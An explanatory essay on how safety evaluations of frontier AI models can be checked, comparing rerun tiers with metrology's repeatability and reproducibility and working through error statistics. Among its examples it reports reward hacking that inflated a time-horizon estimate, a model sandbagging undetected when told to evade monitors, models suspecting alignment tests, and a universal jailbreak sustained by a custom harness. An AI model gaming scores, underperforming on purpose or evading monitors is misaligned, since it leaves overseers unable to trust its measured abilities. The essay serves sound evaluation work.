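# Tiers of independence in verifying frontier AI safety evaluations

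## What a lab's safety result is and what it means to confirm it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The companies that build them, called labs, test each new model for dangerous abilities and bad behavior. They usually publish the results in a document called a system card when they release the model. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the Astra model can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It also reports that the model resists manipulation by users better than its predecessor did, and that OpenAI has strengthened its protections accordingly.

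Statements like these rest on evaluations. An evaluation is a test of a model, consisting of some tasks, a way of running the model on them, and a way of scoring the results. A safety claim is the further statement that a model or system is safe enough, either because its abilities fall below some danger threshold or because the safeguards around it are adequate. There is much room for error between the tasks and the claim, and confirming a safety result means finding out whether such an error has occurred. This is hard because a repeated test can easily repeat the error.

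### From tasks to a claim

In an April 2026 evaluation, for example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could carry out cyberattacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network that AISI built, "The Last Ones", which an attacker can take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to do this. The model made ten attempts, each with a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text, often short words, that a model reads and writes). It took over the network in three of them and completed 22 steps on average. AISI concluded that the model is at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once it has access to them.

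The first thing to check is the tasks, which stand in for a real danger and can be easier or harder than it. AISI's network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. On "Cooling Tower", a network that simulates industrial equipment, the model failed, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. Some tasks are broken because a file is missing, a tool works only sometimes, or the answer key is wrong. Contamination instead raises scores. If the model met the tasks or their answers in training, or can look them up, a high score may reflect memory or lookup rather than skill. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI was concerned enough about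 contamination to build a new version from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently.

A safety result also depends on which version of the model was tested. A lab saves many versions, called checkpoints, as it develops a model, and the one tested may not be the one the public gets. Outside evaluators have often worked only on the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that some of the worst risks may arise long before then, while the lab is using the model internally.

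The harness is the software around the model during a test: prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic. It can determine whether an ability shows up at all. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the harness used compaction, a method for preserving the relevant parts of a long session. Elicitation is the related work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, for instance by writing better prompts, training it further on similar tasks or giving it a larger budget. Poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Evaluators can also make a model look more capable than it is if they tune their methods on the tasks they later score. In AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the institute's first year of testing, the remedy is to keep the tasks used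 for tuning separate from those used for scoring.

A result can also be wrong because someone set the test up incorrectly. Nineteen days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, one of the evaluations in the card, because of a misconfiguration.

Next, a grader decides whether each output passes or fails. Grading is mechanical when the model has to retrieve a hidden string of text from a computer. For open-ended answers, AISI has used an AI grader with a rubric written by experts, and has calibrated the grader's marks against human experts' marks. A capable model can also get credit for reward hacking, which means exploiting a shortcut instead of doing the work. METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate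 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes were reward hacking, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

The last step, from score to threshold, takes judgment. A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. No set of tasks covers all such systems, so someone has to decide whether a given score is enough. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. At release, it said the model meets that level. A lab that places a model below a threshold makes the same kind of judgment with less evidence.

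### Three kinds of claim

What counts as an error depends on what the lab is claiming. OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claims: the most a model can do, how well safeguards hold, and how models compare. Each kind needs different tests.

Evaluators should test the limits of a model's capabilities with the strongest setup a capable user could reasonably bring, and test its safeguards with attacks as strong as those they expect from the adversary they have in mind. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that works across many forbidden requests. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that kept the pattern in place over a whole session. If they had tried only simple prompts, they could have claimed only that the safeguards resist simple prompts.

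Comparing models requires the same tasks, scoring and budget for each, and either a shared harness or a standard set of harnesses. These conditions can make it harder to find a model's maximum capability, because a shared harness may lack a feature that the model needs. A fair ranking of two models can therefore be a poor guide to how dangerous either of them is.

A lab can also easily make a comparison that is not quite fair. To measure resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI ran Astra and its predecessors on a fixed set of hostile prompts. Attacker models had written those prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI notes that lower scores for the earlier models are therefore expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that played no part in Astra's training. That is a sensible check on whether Astra learned something general, but the comparison still favors Astra because those prompts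 were also written to defeat earlier models.

The difference between the kinds of claim is clearest when evaluators switch the safeguards off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, took over the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. This is strong evidence about capability but no evidence about what a member of the public could get the released product to do. OpenAI leaves aside a further kind of claim, about whether a model tends to misbehave on its own, and says evaluating it needs more work.

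### Why "we found nothing" is harder to confirm

AISI needed only one genuine success to show that Mythos Preview could take over its network. If all ten attempts had failed, AISI could have concluded only that the model did not do so under those conditions. To conclude that the model *cannot* do it, AISI would have to know that the tasks worked, the harness was good enough, the budget was large enough, the model was trying, and nobody else could have got it to perform better.

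Let *C* be the model's success rate with the best harness and budget that a determined attacker could bring, and let *s* be its success rate under the evaluator's conditions. Leaving chance and cheating aside, *s* ≤ *C*, which is what evaluators mean when they call a score a lower bound on capability. A high *s* therefore implies a high *C*, but *C* could still be anything if *s* is zero.

When attempts are few, a model that can succeed may also fail every one by chance. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model with a true success rate of 30%, the rate that AISI observed for Mythos Preview, would fail ten times in a row about 3% of the time and three times in a row about 34% of the time. Even ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%,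 at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker could accept a 26% rate, which means about one success in four attempts. For this reason, OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate.

More attempts reduce this uncertainty, but they don't correct for a budget that is too small. No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have correctly reported that every model failed, and readers would have wrongly concluded that none could complete it. A fixed budget also runs out on the longest tasks first, so it especially understates models' ability to do long tasks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models, found that performance rose log-linearly with computing budget, and each tenfold increase brought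 roughly the same gain. It found no plateau, so there is no obvious budget at which to stop.

The model may also not be trying. Safeguards can make it refuse tasks, and refusals look like failures unless evaluators count them separately. A more troubling possibility is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.5 for this by indicating to it that high scores might lead the developer to block its deployment or make it unlearn the ability. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the comparison samples. It may therefore behave differently when it does not suspect a test. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform without being detected when instructed to evade OpenAI's monitors. This does not show that Astra does so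 unprompted, but it does mean that a clean monitoring record is weak evidence of honest effort.

Positive findings can be wrong too, as METR's correction shows, but in that case reviewers could examine the runs in which the model had apparently succeeded. Checking a negative finding means considering all the runs that nobody tried. At best, an evaluator can try many of them and report how close the model came. A model that stalls at step 9 of 32 and gains nothing from a larger budget is more reassuring than one that stalls at step 31 and is still improving. Claims about safeguards have the same weakness, because "we found no jailbreak" also describes a failed search.

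### Who produces the evidence

Most safety evaluation is done by the labs' own teams, who build the models, test them and write the system cards. Outside the labs, METR is best known for its time-horizon measurements. Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer in pursuit of unintended goals. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organizing outside assessments around verifying or falsifying the developer's safety claims. Among governments, the United Kingdom has AISI, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also works with labs on testing.

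These outsiders sometimes review a lab's tests instead of running their own. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes independent evaluations, expert probing of the model, and reviews of OpenAI's own methods. For gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI asked assessors to review its worst-case experiments because few organizations outside the big labs have the equipment to repeat them. The reviewers' comments led OpenAI to change the procedure, but the review did not produce a second measurement.

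Other industries have a settled vocabulary for who does the checking. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard with the number 17000, sorts checks by the checker's relation to the thing under examination:

- A first-party activity is one that the provider of the thing performs, or the person or organization under assessment.
- A second-party activity is one performed by somebody with a user interest in it, such as a purchaser.
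- A third-party activity is one performed by somebody who is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

An outside consultant who acts on the provider's behalf and under its control still counts as first party. The AI field uses "third party" more loosely, for almost anyone outside the lab. Government institutes are hard to classify because ISO/IEC list regulators that protect consumers and the public among the second parties. AISI is not a regulator, but it tests partly to help its own government prepare, so its category is debatable.

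### Three ways to confirm a result

Suppose a lab called Larkfield reports that its new model fails a cyberattack test. The test simulates a company network that takes 20 steps to fully control. The model made ten attempts, with 10 million tokens each, and never got past step nine. Larkfield claims the model is therefore below its danger threshold for autonomous cyberattacks. Larkfield does not know that its harness deletes the model's older notes, including the passwords it has found, or that the server at step ten never responds.

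In a *self-rerun*, Larkfield repeats the test with its own people, code and machines. It may learn whether the ten failures were bad luck, but the notes will vanish again. In a *second-environment rerun*, essentially the same test runs with a different harness, infrastructure or operator. With a harness that keeps the notes, the model might reach step ten, where the dead server would stop it. In *independent confirmation*, a separate body tests the same claim by its own method, without sharing the elements that could carry the original error. That body might build its own network and find that the model can take it over. If the model failed there too, Larkfield's claim would have much better support.

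These tiers describe how a test is done, while ISO/IEC's parties describe who does it. A firm with no ties to Larkfield that ran Larkfield's tasks on Larkfield's harness would be a third party, but it would still lose the passwords. The tier names don't come from an official standard, and Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in September 2026 that there is no official standard yet for what a rigorous AI audit involves. But six leading companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and those auditors will have to decide whether to repeat the labs' tests or devise their own.

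## What metrology means by repeating and reproducing a measurement

Laboratories that test water, blood or steel had to choose how to check their measurements long before AI companies did. A laboratory that has measured the lead in a water sample can measure it again, send the sample to another laboratory, or ask someone to measure it with a different technique. These checks catch different errors, and metrology, the science of measurement, has exact terms for what each one keeps the same. Because AI labs also build the models being tested, from here on "laboratory" means the tester, as it does in metrology, and "developer" means the company that made the model.

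The terms come from the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM) and from ISO 5725, a standard in several parts from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Eight international organizations write the VIM together as the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). The current edition is the third, JCGM (2012). Voting on a draft of the fourth, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), closed on July 14, 2026. The first part of ISO 5725, ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, is in its second edition, published in 2023.

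### What each term keeps the same

*Precision* is the closeness of agreement between repeated measurements of the same object, or of similar objects, under stated conditions. The conditions matter because agreement is easy to get when nothing changes. JCGM names three sets of them:

| | Repeatability | Intermediate precision | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement procedure | same | same | may differ |
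| Operators | same | may change | different |
| Measuring system | same | may change | different |
| Operating conditions | same | may change | not specified |
| Location | same | same | different |
| Period | short | extended | not specified |

Repeatability is the precision found under the first set of conditions in the table, and each later term is the precision found under its own set. ISO describes repeatability and reproducibility as two extremes. Results vary least under repeatability conditions, which hold constant every factor that influences them, and most under reproducibility conditions, where some or all of those factors vary. Intermediate precision lies between the two, and ISO (2023) covers it in a separate part of the standard.

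JCGM adds in a note that anyone who specifies reproducibility conditions should list what changed and what did not, as far as practical. Without that list, "another team reproduced the result" could mean that the team moved the same instrument to a new building or that it built its own setup from scratch.

JCGM and ISO differ over the measurement procedure, the detailed description that an operator follows. JCGM lets laboratories use different procedures and still counts their agreement as reproducibility. ISO is concerned with the quality of a single method and assumes that everyone measures the identical item "in exactly the same way". This difference determines whether an outsider who runs a developer's own code has tested anything except the developer's execution of it.

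### Trueness and bias

Precision doesn't measure whether results are right. Larkfield's ten attempts all failed, so they agreed perfectly. Further attempts would also have failed, because the harness kept deleting the passwords.

*Trueness* is how close the average of infinitely many repeated measurements would come to a reference value. Averaging infinitely many measurements would remove random error and leave only systematic error, which stays constant or varies predictably from one measurement to the next. JCGM defines *bias* as an estimate of this systematic error, but many people use the word for the error itself, as this section does. According to ISO, the term "trueness" was invented because doctors and lawyers, among others, had philosophical objections to the word "bias". ISO uses *accuracy* for trueness and precision together.

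To measure bias, a laboratory needs a reference value. This can be a known true value, an agreed value, or the value of a measurement standard with negligible uncertainty. A chemist can check an instrument's bias by buying a certified sample with a known lead content, but AI evaluators have no equivalent, such as a model with a certified ability to attack company networks. This is the largest practical difference between the two fields, so evaluators can often measure their precision but can only offer arguments about their bias.

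### Splitting a result into its parts

ISO 5725 has a simple statistical model of where the variation in results comes from. Takeshita, Ikeuchi and Suzuki (2026), in *Statistical Evaluation of Measurement Precision in Linear Dose-Response Relationships via Interlaboratory Studies*, give its basic form, which in slightly plainer letters is:

*y* = *m* + *L* + *e*

Here *y* is a single result. The general mean, *m*, is what laboratories using the method would get on average. The laboratory effect, *L*, is the amount by which one laboratory runs high or low because of its equipment, its staff or its habits. It stays the same every time that laboratory repeats the measurement, but differs from one laboratory to the next. The random error, *e*, is new in every run. The model treats *L* and *e* as independent of each other, each with an average of zero, so their variances (the squares of their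 standard deviations) add up:

reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance

Takeshita and colleagues point out that engineers who check measuring instruments in "gauge R&R" studies use "reproducibility" for only the between-laboratory part of the variation. Readers therefore need to check which convention a reproducibility figure follows.

The general mean need not be the true value. If the method itself reads low, then every laboratory that uses it correctly will read low. To make this visible, let *t* be the true value and *b* the bias of the method, so that *m* = *t* + *b* and

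*y* = *t* + *b* + *L* + *e*

Suppose that Larkfield also has a set of cyber tasks with a score from 0 to 100. Repeated runs in one laboratory have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the laboratory effects have a standard deviation of 4. The standard error of the average, meaning its typical distance from the general mean, then depends on how people spread the runs:

| Design | Calculation | Standard error |
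|---|---|---|
| One run in one laboratory | √(4² + 1.5²) | 4.3 points |
| Ten runs in one laboratory | √(4² + 1.5²/10) | 4.0 points |
| One run in each of two laboratories | √((4² + 1.5²)/2) | 3.0 points |
| One run in each of five laboratories | √((4² + 1.5²)/5) | 1.9 points |

Nine extra runs in the same laboratory reduce Larkfield's error by about a quarter of a point. Even a million runs could not bring the error below 4 points, because they all contain the same *L*. One run in each of two laboratories gives an error below 4 points.

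Larkfield would not notice the problem from its own results. Its ten scores scatter by about 1.5 points, so the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.5/√10, or about 0.5 points. The true standard error is eight times as large. Larkfield's arithmetic is correct, but its figure covers only the variation between runs in its own laboratory, and readers will take it to be the full uncertainty in the model's score.

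The same figures help in interpreting disagreements between results. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, two runs in one laboratory will differ by less than about 4 points 95% of the time. Single runs in two different laboratories can differ by up to about 12 points without anything having gone wrong. If an outside evaluator gets 52 where Larkfield got 44, the 8-point difference does not show that Larkfield made an error.

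### What more laboratories cannot fix

None of these designs reduces the bias, *b*. Suppose that the model's true score, with the best harness an attacker could use, is 60, that the danger threshold is 55, and that the method reads 12 points low. Five laboratories will then average about 48, with a standard error of 1.9, so the result looks safely below the threshold when the true score is above it. The additional laboratories add a good deal of confidence but almost no accuracy. With the bias included, the typical distance from the true score is 12.2 points with five laboratories and 12.7 with ten runs in one.

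For claims about what a model cannot do, *b* also tends to be negative, because a score is only a lower bound on capability and weak elicitation lowers it. Averaging results from more laboratories does not cancel errors that always have the same sign.

Whether an error belongs to *L* or to *b* depends on what the laboratories share. If only Larkfield uses the harness that deletes passwords, the deletion is a laboratory effect, and comparison with four other laboratories would expose it. If Larkfield sends the harness to the other four, the deletion becomes part of the method's bias, and the comparison would not reveal it.

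The between-laboratory variance in the example is 4², or 16. Suppose 12 of those 16 units come from differences between harnesses. If all five laboratories adopt Larkfield's harness, their results will be closer together, and the standard error they calculate from the spread will fall from 1.9 points to 1.1. But every result now includes whatever error Larkfield's harness has, so the real standard error of their average is √(12 + (4 + 1.5²)/5), or about 3.6 points, nearly double the original 1.9. Evaluators who standardize their tools to make results comparable should expect this, and it's a reason to be suspicious of very close agreement between laboratories that have a lot in common.

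Laboratory effects of this size occur in practice. Takeshita and colleagues analyzed a study in which five laboratories put nanomaterials into the windpipes of rats of the same strain and age, then examined fluid from the lungs. For LDH, an enzyme that leaks out of damaged cells, the between-laboratory variance was 1.35 and the repeatability variance 0.119 (both on a logarithmic scale), a ratio of about eleven to one. Among rats that received no nanomaterial, one laboratory's lowest LDH reading was 422 units per liter, while the highest at any of the other four was 66. That laboratory could have repeated its measurements and got consistent results without discovering the discrepancy. Takeshita and colleagues suggest sample handling or calibration as possible causes, but the study had no reference value, so it cannot show whether the outlying laboratory was the one in error.

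The ratio won't be the same for every quantity. For total protein in the same fluid, Takeshita and colleagues report the reverse, with a variance of 0.025 between laboratories and 0.086 within them. These variances are hard to reconcile with their raw data, in which values for untreated rats are between 7 and 9 in one laboratory and 63 or more in another. In any case, evaluators would have to estimate both variances for their own tests, and a single laboratory can estimate only the variance within it.

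### Where the three tiers fit

A self-rerun takes place under repeatability conditions if Larkfield repeats the test the same afternoon with the same engineer and servers. If a different engineer repeats it two months later on new machines, it takes place under intermediate precision conditions. The second rerun is more informative because some factors that were constant in the first can vary. But neither reveals Larkfield's laboratory effect as a whole, and neither provides information about *b*.

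The second-environment rerun fits less well, because it covers several situations. If an outside body runs Larkfield's tasks with its own staff and a different harness on its own machines, these are reproducibility conditions in JCGM's sense. If Larkfield switches to a different harness, the location stays the same, so the nearest term is intermediate precision. But that term requires the same procedure, and it's not obvious whether a harness belongs to the procedure or to the measuring system. Its servers and tools are like a chemist's instruments, while its prompts, number of retries and rule for when to give up are more like the written instructions. Changing the harness usually changes both, so the rerun usually tests a part of the method that ISO's model would hold constant. This makes the second tier somewhat stronger than its place in the metrological scheme suggests.

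The location part of the definition also fits AI badly. A chemical measurement repeated in another city is exposed to different air, water and staff habits, but a software test moved to another data center may run under the same conditions as before. An evaluator could therefore satisfy this part of the definition without varying anything that matters.

The mismatch is worst for outsiders. In ISO's standard, the laboratories are separate organizations, but they all follow the same method. An independent firm that downloads Larkfield's code, runs it correctly and gets Larkfield's score has achieved full reproducibility without testing the method. When two laboratories use the same method, the difference between their results is *L*₁ − *L*₂ plus random error. The bias *b* is in both results and cancels, so no comparison of this kind can reveal it, however many firms take part and however honest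 they are.

Independent confirmation is the tier at which *b* affects the comparison between results. If two laboratories use methods with biases *b*₁ and *b*₂, the difference between their results also contains *b*₁ − *b*₂, so a large bias in one method can show up. JCGM would still call this reproducibility, since its note allows different procedures. ISO classes it as a comparison of alternative methods rather than a matter of precision. ISO's classification suits safety claims better because it separates checking a method from checking how well someone carried it out.

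Even so, a second method does not provide a reference value, so a gap between the two results does not show which of them is wrong. If both methods have the same bias, there will be no gap. The second method must also be precise enough to reveal a bias. If it is as noisy as Larkfield's, single runs of the two tests could differ by about 12 points through noise alone, so one run of each would be weak evidence of a 12-point bias. How much agreement between two tests should raise confidence in a claim is a separate question of probability.

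### Other meanings of "reproducible" and "replicable"

Computer scientists and research funders use the same words with different meanings. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, awards badges to papers whose results others have checked. Since August 2020, it has called a result *repeatable* if the same team can obtain it again with the same setup, *reproducible* if a different team can obtain it with the original team's materials, and *replicable* if a different team can obtain it with materials it developed independently.

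Before that date, the ACM used "reproducible" and "replicable" the other way round. It swapped them on the recommendation of a US standards body, to match wider scientific usage. The older definitions were closer to those in metrology, where reproducibility involves different measuring systems. "Reproduced" may therefore have opposite meanings in a computing paper from 2018 and one from 2022, even if both follow the ACM.

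*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science*, a 2019 report by the US National Academies, distinguishes the two terms differently. It defines *reproducibility* as getting consistent results from the same input data with the same code and conditions of analysis. It defines *replicability* as getting consistent results across studies that address the same question, each using its own data. Neither definition depends on who does the work.

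For most research software these schemes can live side by side, but in an AI evaluation they come apart, because running the model again produces new data. If an evaluator saves the transcripts of Larkfield's runs and recalculates the score from them, that is reproduction in the National Academies' sense. If the evaluator runs Larkfield's harness on the model once more, the outputs are new, and the same word no longer applies:

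| What someone does | Metrology | ACM | National Academies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another team recalculates the score from saved transcripts | no new measurement | reproducibility | reproducibility |
| The developer runs its own test again | repeatability or intermediate precision | repeatability | replicability |
| Another team runs the developer's test | reproducibility | reproducibility | replicability |
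| Another team builds and runs its own test | reproducibility (JCGM) or a comparison of methods (ISO) | replicability | replicability |

The third row is the most likely to mislead. The National Academies' definitions would allow it to be called "independently replicated", but the ACM's would not, because the ACM reserves "replicated" for work with new materials. Chemists can avoid this problem by using "interlaboratory precision", which is hard to mistake for a test of the method. The terminology of IUPAC, the international union of chemists, lists it as an occasional synonym for *measurement reproducibility*. From here on, "reproducibility" has its metrological sense.

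### Whether an AI score is a measurement at all

Someone could object that all of this applies to lead in water but not to AI. A water sample has a lead content whether or not anybody measures it, whereas a model's score changes with the prompt, the budget and the harness, and may also change with what the model infers about the purpose of the test. On this view, the score doesn't measure a stable quantity, so it makes no sense to ask how far it is from the true value.

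The part of the objection about randomness is weak. JCGM includes "counting of entities" in measurement, and a success rate is a count of successes divided by a count of attempts. The rate at which one checkpoint succeeds with one harness and one budget is a definite quantity, even though each attempt may turn out differently. A saved checkpoint, unlike a rat, does not change between runs. This reply fails if the developer changes the model but keeps the product name, because the repeated measurements are then of different objects.

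The dependence on budget and harness is a more serious problem, but a familiar one in metrology. A steel rod's length depends on its temperature, so metrologists specify the length at 20 °C and correct any measurement made at 23 °C. JCGM also recognizes that no definition is complete. The details a definition omits create *definitional uncertainty*, which better measurement cannot remove, so many metrologists speak of a set of true values instead of a single one. "The model's ability to carry out cyberattacks" omits many such details. Performance in AISI's tests kept rising with the computing budget, so this ability has no single value unless the definition specifies a budget.

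Evaluators can reduce the definitional uncertainty by including the budget, the harness and the checkpoint in the definition, but they can also make the definition too narrow. JCGM requires a description of the quantity that suits the intended use of the result, and "the success rate of this checkpoint with Larkfield's harness at 10 million tokens" is precise but isn't the risk people are concerned about. A narrower definition makes the quantity easier to measure but makes it harder to get from the score to a safety claim.

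Some statements about AI safety are not measurements even under a broad definition. JCGM excludes *nominal properties*, which have no magnitude, such as a person's sex or the color of a paint sample. A grader who sorts one output into "pass" or "fail" is classifying it, although the proportion of passes is a count. Danger levels such as OpenAI's "Critical" are *ordinal*. They have an order, but the distance between two levels has no meaning. JCGM does count ordinal properties as quantities, and the new edition will too if the draft is not changed. But ISO limits its model to results on a continuous scale, so standard-error calculations don't apply to a verdict that a model is below Critical. They do apply to a percentage score, though at best approximately when there are few attempts.

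The vocabulary is beginning to cover such cases. The draft from ISO/IEC has a new chapter on the "examination" of nominal properties, with its own terms for uncertainty and calibration. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) describe a workshop on AI in November 2025, which concluded that metrologists and AI researchers need a shared terminology. JCGM's own two working groups could not agree on a new definition of measurement uncertainty, and the draft that came before the meeting kept the old one.

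The remaining objection is that a test may change the model's behavior. JCGM also allows for this. A voltmeter can draw enough current from a battery to lower the voltage it is supposed to measure, but the undisturbed voltage can be calculated from the internal resistances of the battery and the meter. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, is a disturbance of the same general kind. The concept of a true value still applies, since the model does behave in some way when no one is testing it, but nobody has a formula for the correction that metrology calls for. GPT-5.5 often suspected a test when Apollo Research examined it, and nobody can calculate how it would have behaved if it had suspected nothing. If the model behaves differently in anything that looks like a test, the resulting error belongs to *b*, and a second evaluator with a different but equally artificial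 test will share it.

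## The first tier: the lab runs its own test again

In a self-rerun, the company that first ran a test has the same checkpoint attempt it again. The company uses its own people, code and machines, and keeps the tasks, harness, budget, grader and scoring rule the same. Only things that nobody fixed can vary, such as the model's random choices, the state of the servers, the date, and perhaps the person who starts the run. Recalculating a score from saved transcripts is not a self-rerun, because the model makes no new attempts, but it can expose some mistakes that a rerun would miss.

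This is the cheapest kind of confirmation. Its main use is to find out how much of a result was luck.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token at a time and normally picks each one at random, with more likely tokens picked more often. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most likely token, two runs can differ. Tiny rounding errors depend on how the servers group and divide their work, and these errors can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so a single different token can change the rest of the output.

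Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They ran three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, ten times each, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The highest and lowest scores among ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setup, and temperature zero did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was the same for 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. One run then searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place. The other searched the whole folder and solved the problem.

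A company might still lower the temperature to try to make its runs agree. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this because it changes the model's behavior and can bias the score. Bjarnason and colleagues found that, in one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. A company that tested it at zero would have understated its ability by 11 percentage points, and every rerun at zero would have supported the wrong figure. Another model, Devstral-2, scored about the same at both temperatures, so evaluators can't assume the size of the effect.

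### What a rerun can and cannot catch

| Error | Does a self-rerun reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Luck in a small number of attempts | Yes, with enough new attempts |
| A lucky run picked for the report | Usually |
| A server or tool that fails now and then | Usually |
| A slip that someone made once, such as loading the wrong checkpoint | Usually |
| A slip saved in a settings file or in the analysis code | No |
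| Tasks that are broken or unlike the real danger | No |
| A grader that passes or fails the wrong outputs | No |
| Weak elicitation | No |
| A danger threshold set too high | No |

For a claim that a model is below a threshold, the "lucky" run is the one with the lowest score. The median standard deviation between identical runs in the SWE-bench experiment was 1.5 points. At that level of noise, the lowest of ten runs will on average be about 2.3 points below the model's true average, and an eleventh run will score higher than it ten times out of eleven. Even an honest team may select a low score this way, by looking for a bug and rerunning the test after a worryingly high score, then stopping when the score is reassuring. The remedy is to report every run, including any that were discarded and why.

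Infrastructure failures are routine. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an evaluation of about 1,000 runs that should take a day but usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the infrastructure breaks or the tasks need fixing. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems on two of its models because of infrastructure trouble. A rerun will reveal such failures if they affect different tasks each time. But the dead server at step ten of Larkfield's network fails every time, so a rerun makes the failure look like a limit of the model.

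Rerunning a test also catches some clerical slips but not others. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a statistical technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The mistake was in the analysis, so running new attempts through the same analysis would have repeated it. Someone could have found it by rechecking the calculation on the old data, without running the model at all.

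### Attempts and tasks

How many repeats are useful depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Miller treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible tasks. If the test has *n* tasks and the model makes *K* attempts at each, then

variance of the average score = (between-task variance + within-task variance / *K*) / *n*

The between-task variance reflects how much the model's success rate differs from one task to another, and the within-task variance reflects how much its results vary between attempts at the same task. More attempts per task reduce only the within-task part, whereas more tasks reduce both.

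In Miller's worked example, the model's success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which makes the between-task variance 1/12 and the within-task variance 1/6. For a test with 100 tasks, the standard errors are then:

| Attempts per task | Standard error for these 100 tasks | Standard error for all tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 2.9 points | 4.1 points |
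| 5 | 1.8 points | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 1.3 points | 3.2 points |
| No limit | 0 | 2.9 points |

A company that repeated this test forever would know exactly how the model does on these 100 tasks but would still be uncertain by 2.9 points about tasks of the same kind. Four attempts at each of 100 tasks give a standard error of 3.5 points. One attempt at each of 400 tasks costs about as much to run and gives 2.5, which no number of repeats on the original 100 could achieve. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) calculate that, for a budget of 400 attempts, 100 tasks with four attempts each have a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 attempts each. They assume that the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance, but with Miller's figures the reduction would still be 62%. However, someone has to write the extra tasks, and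 building a realistic simulated network takes far more work than running the test again.

The two standard errors in the table are easy to confuse. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that evaluators who measure noise by rerunning the same questions miss the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Another common mistake is to treat every attempt as independent. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks then count as 1,000 separate tasks, which gives a standard error of 1.6 points. That is too large for the score on those 100 tasks and half the correct figure for the score on tasks of this kind in general. Miller warns against this mistake, but the formula that Mustahsan and colleagues give for confidence intervals treats attempts as independent. It is safer to average the attempts at each task first and calculate the standard error from the 100 averages.

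Tasks can also be less independent than they look. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error about three times as large. Cyber tasks that share a network or a piece of software could have the same problem.

### How many attempts are enough

No single number of repeats suits every test, but a company can work out how many it needs. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe the method used for Inspect Evals, a public collection of more than 70 tests. They run a model ten times on each of 100 randomly chosen tasks and estimate the variance within tasks and between tasks. They then choose a number of repeats per task, *K*, large enough that the within-task variance divided by *K* is small compared with the between-task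 variance. Repeats beyond that number add little precision.

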